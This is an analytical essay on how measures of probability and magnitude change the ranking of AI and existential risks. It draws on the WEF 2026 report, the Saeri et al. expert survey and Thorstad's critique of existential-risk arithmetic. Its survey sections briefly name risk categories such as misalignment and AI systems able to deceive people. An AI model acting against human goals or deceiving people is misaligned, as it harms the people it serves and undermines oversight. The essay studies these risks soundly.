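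which is the ordinary product multiplied by a number between 1 and 2. A 50% chance of 100 deaths has an expected harm of 50 and a weighted harm of 75. A 1% chance of 4,000 deaths has an expected harm of 40 and a weighted harm of about 80, so a cautious person puts it first.

This weighting can change the order of two risks only if their expected harms are within a factor of two of each other. Estimates for most AI risks are uncertain by far more than that, so it will rarely decide the ranking. It also doesn't stop vast, improbable harms from dominating the ranking, because it nearly doubles their weight. It does make Pascal harder to persuade with a promised reward, since a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as one in a trillion trillion, but the mugger can promise a larger reward.

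Philosophers disagree about whether such caution is rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects arguments from two critics who think people should always maximize ordinary expected utility. Richard Pettigrew argues that the ordinary theory can represent a cautious person's preferences, and Rachael Briggs argues that people who weight risks lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. A public body could avoid the dispute by reporting probability times magnitude and stating separately how much extra it would pay to avoid the worst outcomes.

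### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance and consequences of rare accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. They trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, for example, and estimate the probability of each. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version for general-purpose AI, with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

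The adaptation has to be substantial because neural networks are hard to divide into separate parts, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. With a power grid, by contrast, an engineer can combine the known failure rates of generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to work through a taxonomy of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what parts of society it could affect. In one exercise, the assessor imagines a single ability at the highest plausible level, keeps everything else fixed, and looks for new ways the system could cause harm. The assessor then traces each route from the system to the people it would hurt. The method favors broad coverage over precision, on the principle that choosing the right question often matters more than answering it well.

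Assessors place both likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving point estimates. The severity bands come with concrete examples of each level of harm to different parts of society. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card with totals for all the risks. This is close to Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences. Because the bands stand for quantities, they avoid the worst problem with multiplying ranks.

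Multiplying a range of probabilities by a range of magnitudes gives only a rough estimate of expected harm. If a risk has a yearly chance between 0.1% and 1% and would kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, its expected harm is between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year. We can rank it below a risk with a million expected deaths a year, but we can't tell whether it ranks above or below one with 200. An open-ended top band such as "more than a million deaths" would make the estimate even rougher, because nearly all the expected harm from a heavy-tailed risk could come from outcomes that kill far more than a million people.

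Adding the rows together can count the same event twice, so Kaplan and Garrick recommend categories that don't overlap. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their hazard categories overlap, because real AI risks are connected and strict boundaries could leave gaps. The overlap makes risks easier to find, but an assessor who finds the same disaster under both "cybersecurity knowledge" and "access to computer networks" has to merge the two entries before calculating a total. For dangers that nobody has foreseen, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adding an ample buffer to the estimate, which serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

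Other researchers want a more precise result. The 2025 methodology for quantitative risk modeling, for example, aims at a single figure for yearly damage. For a disaster without precedent, such a figure can look much better supported than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues also let readers group the scenarios into narrower categories, which is useful when one risk dominates the total. If nine risks have 100 expected deaths each and a tenth risk has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, the total is about 80 million expected deaths. A hospital regulator who eliminated the first nine risks would barely change that total.

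## How does the order of AI risks change when the measure changes?

Two recent surveys are detailed enough to show how the order of risks depends on the measure. In one, AI ranks 5th, 8th or 30th among 33 global risks, depending on the question. In the other, which compares 24 AI risks, three risks tie for first place on average severity, but their chances of causing a catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points.

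### Three places for AI in one survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers many kinds of risk, from war to inflation. The Forum surveyed people in business, government, universities, international organizations and civil society between 12 August and 22 September 2025, and used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses.

Respondents first chose the one risk on the list of 33 that they thought most likely to present "a material crisis on a global scale" in 2026. Then 1,105 of them rated the "likely impact (severity)" of the risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The World Economic Forum defines severity as the effect on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. It ranked the risks by their average scores.

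| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity, two years | Severity, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |
| Societal polarization | 4th | 3rd | 9th |

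AI ranked 8th, with votes from 4% of respondents, or about 52 people. Cyber insecurity ranked 9th with 3%, or about 39 people, so the two were about a dozen votes apart.

These votes show how many people put a risk first, not how likely they think it is. A risk that everybody considered the second most likely would get no votes. This may be why AI ranks 8th for 2026 but 30th for a two-year period that includes 2026. Suppose 40 people in 1,000 name AI as the most likely crisis and give it a severity of 7, while the other 960 give it a 3. AI's average severity would be 3.16. A risk that nobody names but everybody scores at 4 would rank below AI on votes and above it on severity.

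The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's 30th place. Respondents may see harm from AI as still distant, or they may count it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If they count it elsewhere, AI's low rank partly reflects how the Forum divided its list. Misinformation, which AI makes cheaper to produce, ranked 2nd over the same two years, and cyber insecurity ranked 6th.

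Over ten years, AI climbs 25 places, the largest rise of any risk. Biodiversity loss climbs 24, from 26th to 2nd, but its score increases most sharply. AI can climb more places with a smaller increase in score because even a small increase can lift a risk past many others if their scores are close together.

Geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use sanctions, investment limits and supply chains against one another, falls from 1st to 19th. It is also the only risk with a lower severity score over ten years than over two. Total harm over ten years can't be less than total harm over the first two, so respondents seem to have pictured conditions near the end of each period instead of adding up the harm. The Forum also describes its time frames as 2026, 2028 and 2036. If so, the ten-year column is closer to a forecast of the risk level in 2036 than to risk summed over a decade. Somebody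 picturing 2036 might leave out an AI disaster in 2029, which would count in full toward the sum.

Respondents also had to decide whether severity included likelihood. Someone who expects a 1% chance of an enormous AI disaster by 2028 could reasonably answer 7, for the size of the disaster, or 1, for the small amount of harm they expect on average. The Forum asked for likelihood and impact separately through the 2021 edition, then replaced both with severity in the 2022 edition. Readers of the 2026 report therefore can't tell whether AI rises to 5th because respondents think a disaster will become more likely or would be worse.

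### How 272 experts scored 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for a probability at each level of severity, so the same answers can produce several rankings. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

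The 24 risks come from a classification of 1,725 AI risks that other researchers had listed. They range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with human goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 experts were eligible to rate environmental harm and 163 to rate lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The definitions cover ten kinds of harm, including these three:

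| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
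| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the study.

Experts did this exercise for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations continue their existing practices but add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. The experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

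The published probabilities are averages across the experts. An average of 21.5% for catastrophe could mean that most experts gave a figure close to 21.5%, or that a few gave very high figures and the rest low ones. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extremes, especially the probability of catastrophe.

### Mean level or probability of catastrophe

The paper's five most severe risks are those with the highest mean level. MIT FutureTech's interactive chart *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the mean is calculated by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. For example, a risk with a 20% probability of being negligible (1), 30% minor (2), 30% substantial (3), 15% severe (4) and 5% catastrophic (5) has a mean of 2.55.

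These are the top five under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean level | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

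"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean level, although the chance of catastrophe is 4.9 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities. The mean can hide this difference because it treats every step between levels as equal. Suppose an assessor moves 4.9 percentage points of probability from catastrophic to severe, which lowers the mean by 0.049, and then moves 4.9 points from negligible to minor, which raises it by 0.049. The two changes cancel out, even though the first lowers the chance of more than a million deaths and the second raises the chance of serious injuries instead of minor ones.

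The intervals show how much each average might have changed with a different selection of experts. If the panels were independent, the 4.9-point gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would have a margin of error of about 6.7 points, so another panel might well have reversed their order. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, with a margin of about 6.6, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

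Some risks outside the top five also have a higher probability of catastrophe than risks inside it. Saeri and colleagues put governance failure at 14% and misalignment (AI that acts against human goals or values) at about 17%. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports 17% for environmental harm, which covers the energy and materials that AI uses. The order of these eight risks by probability of catastrophe is quite different from their order by mean level:

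| Risk | Place among all 24 by mean level | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 4th | 18.0% |
| Misalignment | 6th or lower | About 17% |
| Environmental harm | 6th or lower | 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st | 16.6% |
| Governance failure | 6th or lower | 14% |
| False information | 5th | 12.8% |

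False information drops from 5th when risks are ranked by mean level to 8th at best when they are ranked by chance of catastrophe. Its mean level is high even though few experts expect it to cause a catastrophe, so the experts must have put a lot of probability on the middle levels. Misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower mean. Some experts thought misalignment was unlikely to do harm but could be "rapidly catastrophic" if it did, and others found it implausible with current systems.

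The two measures are easy to mix up. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the top five risks by mean level but describes them as standing out for higher probabilities of catastrophe. Its list includes false information, with a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, and leaves out misalignment, with about 17%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, a chart of the same data, sorts the risks by probability of catastrophe by default. A reader who compares the chart with the paper's top five could easily think that one of them is wrong.

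The order changes again when the ranking assumes pragmatic mitigations, meaning a moderate effort to reduce the risks, instead of no new action. Environmental harm falls only from 17% to 12%, which puts it level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics falls from 16.6% to 7%, well below power centralization (11%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came 8th on this list but 20th by mean level. Experts may worry about harms that the definitions of severity don't capture well. They also chose among all 24 risks, including ones outside their fields, which they may know mainly from the news.

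### A rough conversion to deaths

To convert the levels to deaths, an assessor has to choose a typical death toll for each. Suppose negligible and minor outcomes kill nobody, substantial ones kill 10 people, severe ones 10,000 and catastrophic ones one million. The figures for substantial and severe outcomes are roughly the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, if "severe" starts at 100 deaths. The catastrophic figure is the bottom of its range.

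The catastrophic level then contributes 215,000 expected deaths for dangerous capabilities, 210,000 for weapons and cyberattacks, 166,000 for competitive dynamics and 128,000 for false information. The lower levels can add at most 10,000 to any of these totals, the same amount that one percentage point of catastrophe probability adds. Under these assumptions, ranking all 24 risks by expected deaths gives the same order as ranking them by probability of catastrophe, except that risks less than one point apart might swap places. Dangerous capabilities might swap with weapons and cyberattacks, for example, because they are half a point apart.

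The result depends on the number of deaths assumed for a severe outcome, because that level covers from about a hundred deaths to a million. If a severe outcome typically killed 500,000 people, competitive dynamics would make up for its lower chance of catastrophe if its chance of a severe outcome were only about 10 percentage points higher than that of dangerous capabilities.

A larger problem is the assumption that every catastrophe kills a million people. An expert could give a risk a high probability of catastrophe because it might cost $100 billion or end democracy worldwide, without expecting many deaths. Suppose half of the catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks would kill a million people, a tenth of those from power centralization would, and the rest would kill nobody. The expected deaths are then 105,000 and 18,000, nearly a sixfold difference, although the two probabilities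 of catastrophe are three percentage points apart. The survey didn't ask which kind of harm the experts had in mind, so its results aren't enough to do this calculation properly.

The catastrophic level also has no upper limit. If one in a hundred catastrophes from dangerous capabilities killed all eight billion people, expected deaths from dangerous capabilities would rise from 215,000 to about 17 million. If one in twenty misalignment catastrophes killed everyone, misalignment would rank first, with about 68 million expected deaths. Both fractions are invented, but the published levels are consistent with either.

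Forecasts with a higher threshold give some idea of how much this could matter. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths and forecasters gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Multiplying these probabilities by 800 million gives 80,000 to 2.8 million expected deaths. The rarest disasters could therefore add anywhere from less than half to about thirteen times the 215,000 deaths calculated for dangerous capabilities.

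### One scale for different kinds of harm

The level definitions also equate deaths with money, at rates that differ between levels. The catastrophic level starts at either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which makes one death equivalent to $100,000. At the bottom of the substantial level, one death is equivalent to $1 million. This difference favors risks that mostly cause financial losses, because they reach the top level more easily than they would at the $1 million rate.

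In a pilot test, the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was $10 billion. Participants objected that this was too low, since estimates of yearly losses from cybercrime already exceed it. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so experts who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to put it in.

Losses can also reach a threshold gradually. One expert wrote that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep losses from AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Losses at that rate would add up to $100 billion over five years, which is catastrophic under the definitions, although each rejected job or loan application is a small event. Another expert pointed out that 200 graphic designers each losing a year's income of $50,000 would cause more than $1 million in damage, even if society as a whole benefited from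 AI. That much damage is already a substantial harm. An expert who pictured a single disaster for each risk would have given much lower figures for both.

A third expert asked whether to measure the total harm or only the harm compared with a world without AI. The expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that performs worse for some groups of patients, which makes them less likely to get a transplant. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that insurance wouldn't cover for the same patients. The estimate could then be responsible for dozens of deaths a year in total, but very few compared with the alternative.

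Harm to democracy is harder to measure than financial or physical harm. Its top level includes permanent authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If that comparison is right, the study understates the risks that threaten democracy relative to those that cause financial losses. Power centralization could then rank first, since its probability of catastrophe is only 3.5 points below that of dangerous capabilities.

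The ten kinds of harm didn't include harm to AI systems or animals. Experts gave low ratings to risks to the welfare of AI systems, but several said they didn't know how to apply the definitions. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts and warned against taking the low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

### Separate panels and a five-year window

A different panel of experts assessed each risk, so differences between the estimates may partly reflect differences between the panels. Specialists in environmental harm may worry about it more than other experts would, and the same is true of specialists in every other field. If every panel exaggerated by the same factor, the order of the risks would stay the same, but the factor may have differed between panels.

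The probabilities are also close together. Under business as usual, all 24 risks have a probability of catastrophe between 5% and 21.5%, a little more than a factor of four apart. Saeri and colleagues consider the probabilities consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". If the errors were as large as a factor of ten and differed between risks, the risks could fall in almost any order. All 24 would score 4 out of 5 on the UK register's likelihood scale.

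Saeri and colleagues chose five years because they thought a shorter period would tie experts too closely to current systems and a longer one would add too much uncertainty. A five-year period leaves out dangers that grow after 2030. If the hazard rate for misalignment rose by half after 2030 while the rate for dangerous capabilities stayed the same, misalignment would have the higher cumulative probability from about 2038 onward, despite being more than four points behind in the survey. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th when they looked two years ahead and 5th when they looked ten years ahead, so an order that holds for five years may not last much longer.

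The experts' expectations for those five years may also be out of date. One predicted that by 2030 the best models would be able to reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. On the trend that METR reported in November 2026, the best public models would reach 40 hours within about two months and 80 within six. They would complete only about half of such tasks at that point, but models still seem likely to reach the expert's range years before 2030. An expert answering today might therefore consider the risks that depend on very capable systems more probable.

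### Risks that overlap

Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. These figures don't establish the probability of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that they didn't ask for the joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%.

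Disagreement among experts is one reason for the correlation. Suppose one of ten experts is certain that all 18 risks will cause catastrophes, and the other nine are certain that none will. The average probability for each risk is 10%. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of at least one catastrophe is also 10%, because either all the catastrophes happen or none do. Real experts are less extreme, but someone who is pessimistic about one AI risk is often pessimistic about others.

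The same disaster can also belong to several risks. If an AI system helps somebody make a biological weapon, the attack fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The probability that at least one of two risks causes a catastrophe is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and weapons and cyberattacks have a 21.0% chance, the chance that at least one of them does depends on how much they overlap. It is 42.5% if the two never cause a catastrophe in the same future, 38% if they are independent, and 21.5% if every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe. To get the right figure for every pair of risks, an assessor would have to ask about 276 pairs, and even those answers wouldn't be enough to combine all 24 risks.

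Some of the risks cause others. A race between companies might lead one of them to release an unsafe model, which regulators fail to stop and terrorists use to make a weapon. This single attack could count toward competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. At a million deaths per catastrophe, the expected deaths for those four risks add up to 731,000. If every catastrophe were of this kind, the correct total would be about 215,000.

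Overlap affects the ranking even if nobody adds the risks together, because a broadly defined risk covers more possible disasters and so tends to be more probable. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both governments' autonomous weapons programs and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. If Saeri and colleagues had split it into two risks that never overlapped, each with half the probability (10.5%), both would have ranked below false information, even though the dangers themselves were the same. The World Economic Forum's list may have similarly lowered AI's ranking over the two-year period, if respondents counted its most immediate harms under misinformation, cyber insecurity and armed conflict.

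One remedy is to keep causes and outcomes in separate lists. Experts would define the outcomes so that no event falls under two of them, then estimate the probability of each. One outcome might be a biological attack that kills more than a million people. They would also estimate how often each cause would contribute to each outcome. If such an attack had a 6% chance, and a race between developers would contribute to a third of such attacks, there would be a 2% chance of an attack to which the race contributed. Other causes could contribute to the same attacks, so the figures for the causes could add up to more than 6%, but the assessor would add up only the probabilities of the outcomes.

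The World Economic Forum collects some information about which risks trigger others. It showed each respondent ten randomly selected risks and asked them to choose up to five others that each was likely to trigger. It then mapped the links that at least 25% of respondents had identified. The map shows which links many respondents think are likely, but if 40% of them chose a link, that doesn't mean one risk has a 40% chance of triggering the other. An assessor would still have to ask for that probability before using the map to correct a ranking.

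## Does the largest risk deserve the first effort?

A funder choosing which risk to address needs to know how much harm the money would prevent, which depends on both the size of the risk and the share of it the money would remove. Suppose one AI risk has 100,000 expected deaths over thirty years and another has 5,000. If $10 million would remove 1% of the first or half of the second, spending it on the larger risk would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, and spending it on the smaller one would prevent 2,500.

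The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who work on existential risk often overlook this when they add up risk over the whole future and then value an action taken today as if it could reduce the entire sum. He makes the argument most fully in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a 2023 working paper that the journal *Ethics* published in 2024.

### Bostrom's millionth of one percentage point

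Thorstad's main example comes from Nick Bostrom. Suppose Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives, since 10^16 × 10^−8 is 10^8.

The multiplication is correct if 10^−8 is a change in the cumulative probability over the whole billion years. To save all 10^16 lives, humanity has to get through ten million centuries, and surviving this one is only the start. If the risk r is the same in every century, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach 10^−8, r can't be higher than about

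ln(10^8) / 10^7 = 18.4 / 10,000,000 = 1.8 × 10^−6

or just under two in a million per century. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^−6, which corresponds to a survival chance of about 10^−7.) Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. At 20% per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros.

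Thorstad concludes that a tiny change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk per century. People alive today can also reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but can hardly affect the risk a million centuries from now. Keeping the average risk per century low would take cooperation between generations that can't monitor or punish one another. If this century carries a risk of one in ten and the target is an average of one in a million, about 100,000 later centuries would have to carry no risk at all to bring the average down to the target.

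But Bostrom doesn't need one action to lower the risk in all ten million centuries. Let q be the chance that humanity lasts the full billion years if it survives this century. Reducing this century's risk by some amount raises the chance of lasting a billion years by that amount times q. If q is 1%, Bostrom's 10^−8 requires reducing this century's risk by 0.0001 percentage points, which a large program might achieve. If q is one in a million, it requires a reduction of a full percentage point. The reduction needed this century therefore depends on q, and Thorstad is right that a reader who sees only "one-millionth of one percentage point" wouldn't guess this.

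### What surviving one century is worth

Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, works out the value of surviving with a simple model that comes from Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century secures v, plus the expected value of all the centuries that might follow:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

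At a risk of 20% per century, surviving is worth five centuries of human life. At 1%, it is worth 100. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk lowers it by f × r, so the action is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk has the same value whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because the starting level cancels out of the calculation. Eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly one century of human life.

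A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less in a more dangerous world, because humanity is unlikely to last long there anyway. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries if the risk is otherwise 20% per century, and 0.5 centuries if it is 2%. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a blog version of the argument, Thorstad points out that people usually describe reductions as a share of the original risk, while Bostrom's claim requires an absolute amount.

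A higher risk makes work on that risk more important if a larger risk leaves more to remove, but a higher background risk, which comes from all the other dangers that could end the future, does not make the work more important. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Vanderbilt University's announcement of Thorstad's research, describes the usual assumption that a higher risk makes the work more important, without distinguishing between the two kinds of risk.

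Background risk can change which measure comes first. Suppose ten billion people are alive throughout each century, so each century contains 10^12 life-years. One measure lowers this century's chance of extinction by one in a million. Another gives a million people 40 more years each, or 40 million life-years in total. If total extinction risk is 1% per century, surviving is worth 10^14 life-years, so the first measure is worth 100 million life-years and ranks first. At 20% per century, it is worth only 5 million life-years and ranks second. Two measures against different extinction risks this century would keep their order, because background risk reduces the value of both by the same factor.

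### The cost of biosecurity

Thorstad tests the argument on a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who asked whether protection against engineered diseases is worth its cost. They imagined spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. Their cost per life-year is $250 billion divided by N × L × R, where N is the number of such catastrophes expected per century, L is the number of life-years at stake and R is the 1% reduction. They set L at 10^16, which is a population of ten billion for a million years. This assumes humanity is certain to last the full million years if it avoids a biological catastrophe.

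Thorstad replaces that certainty with a constant total risk, r, of which b is biological. If the spending removes 1% of the biological risk in every century, the number of life-years it adds is

10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

If it removes 1% only in this century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r. These are the resulting costs per life-year when total risk is 20% per century:

| Biological risk per century | Original cost | Cut in every century | Cut in this century only |
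|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 0.5–2% | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| Model 2: 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| Model 3: 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Given the inputs for Model 1, its original upper cost should be $0.50, not $5. With that correction, allowing for background risk makes every cost in the third column about 400 times the original. This is because the expected benefit of the permanent cut is proportional to 1/r², which is 25 when r is 20%. The original estimate in effect used 10,000 instead, the number of centuries in a million years. When r is 1%, 1/r² is also 10,000, so the original costs hardly change.

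Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities buy a year of life for about $100. Most of the revised costs are well above that, so a donor who shares these assumptions should probably give to those charities instead. A government might still choose biosecurity, because many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, far more than $1,000.

The formula also shows that work on one danger can make work on another more valuable. If better AI safety permanently reduced total risk from 20% per century to 1%, the cost of Model 1's permanent reduction in biological risk would fall below $1 per life-year. An assessor who scores each risk in a register separately would miss this benefit.

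Thorstad also objects to the assumption that ten billion people will live in every future century. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. In one projection, where birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The lives lost to extinction would then number at most about five times today's population. Counting future people would therefore rarely change the order of risks in a register, though Thorstad accepts that a population of digital minds could grow much larger.

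### If the danger passes

The most common reply to Thorstad is that risk won't stay constant. It may be high now, while people are still learning to handle new technologies, and then fall to a low level and stay there. Writers on existential risk call this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

*High risk, low reward* models it as N dangerous centuries with risk r, followed by a lower risk, s, forever. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then has a small value during the dangerous period and a possibly enormous value afterwards:

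f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first two factors are the reduction in this century's risk, the third is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and the last is the value of the safe period. This table gives the total value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk, measured in centuries of human life at today's value:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
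|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same action would be worth 0.1 centuries. The hypothesis can therefore raise the value of the work 1,600-fold, but only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. Thorstad compares the two situations to those of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should take every precaution. If it lasts for a year, precautions on the first day are almost pointless, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

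Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly or so completely. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. For example, uniting the world would give governments reason to protect everyone and not only their own citizens. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so their reason to prevent extinction would grow at most twentyfold.

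Thorstad takes more seriously the economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety. *High risk, low reward* examines Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, which he later developed with Trammell. In the 2020 version, consumption drives the risk. Thorstad objects that the danger from AI or engineered diseases comes mainly from technology, and that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them toward it. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety that benefits everyone.

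*High risk, low reward* leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by bringing other risks under control. This is probably the most important version of the hypothesis for ranking AI risks. It is plausible if AI is mainly a transition risk, but if AI is mainly a state risk, surviving the first century with it gives much less assurance of safety afterwards.

If later centuries will be more valuable than this one, reducing risk now is worth more, but the increase is much smaller when risk is high. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5 centuries like ours when risk is constant at 20% per century, and 50 when it is constant at 0.2%. Faster growth widens the gap because it adds most of the value in centuries that a high-risk world is unlikely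 to reach.

### Actions with permanent effects

An action today could also lower the risk in every later century. In the constant-risk model, removing a fraction f of the risk permanently is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently removing a tenth of it is worth only five-ninths of a century, while removing nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anyone can achieve either permanent reduction, because few institutions founded today will survive for long, let alone have successors in a million years.

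Someone who wants a permanent effect might do better to make a lasting safe period more likely. If later risk would be 0.01% per century, the safe period would be worth about 10,000 centuries. Raising the chance of reaching it by one in 10,000 would therefore be worth one century, as much as eliminating all of this century's risk in the constant-risk model. Even an international agreement on AI development that lasted only twenty years might do this if it shaped how the transition to advanced AI went. Forethought argues that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, which could be another route, though AI could enforce a bad constitution for just as long.

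### How likely does lasting safety have to be?

In December 2025, Thorstad and several critics argued over how much of this depends on evidence. In a blog post of 7 December, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied that a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make reducing extinction risk very valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity before it gets there. Preventing a catastrophe is then 100 times less valuable. But the post also gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, so the average is 10^48. Reducing extinction risk by only 10^−20 would therefore save 10^28 lives, or 10^26 after dividing by 100.

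The post adds that humanity wouldn't have to last very long, because a civilization that spread through space and died out after 10,000 years might still create enormous value each year, for example through digital minds. One commenter suggested that people living around many stars would be very hard to wipe out, but also objected that large promised rewards usually have smaller expected payoffs. Another pointed out that the case for reducing risk now depends on a further claim, that some technology can eliminate nearly all other risks, and that funders who don't believe in superintelligence will reject this claim.

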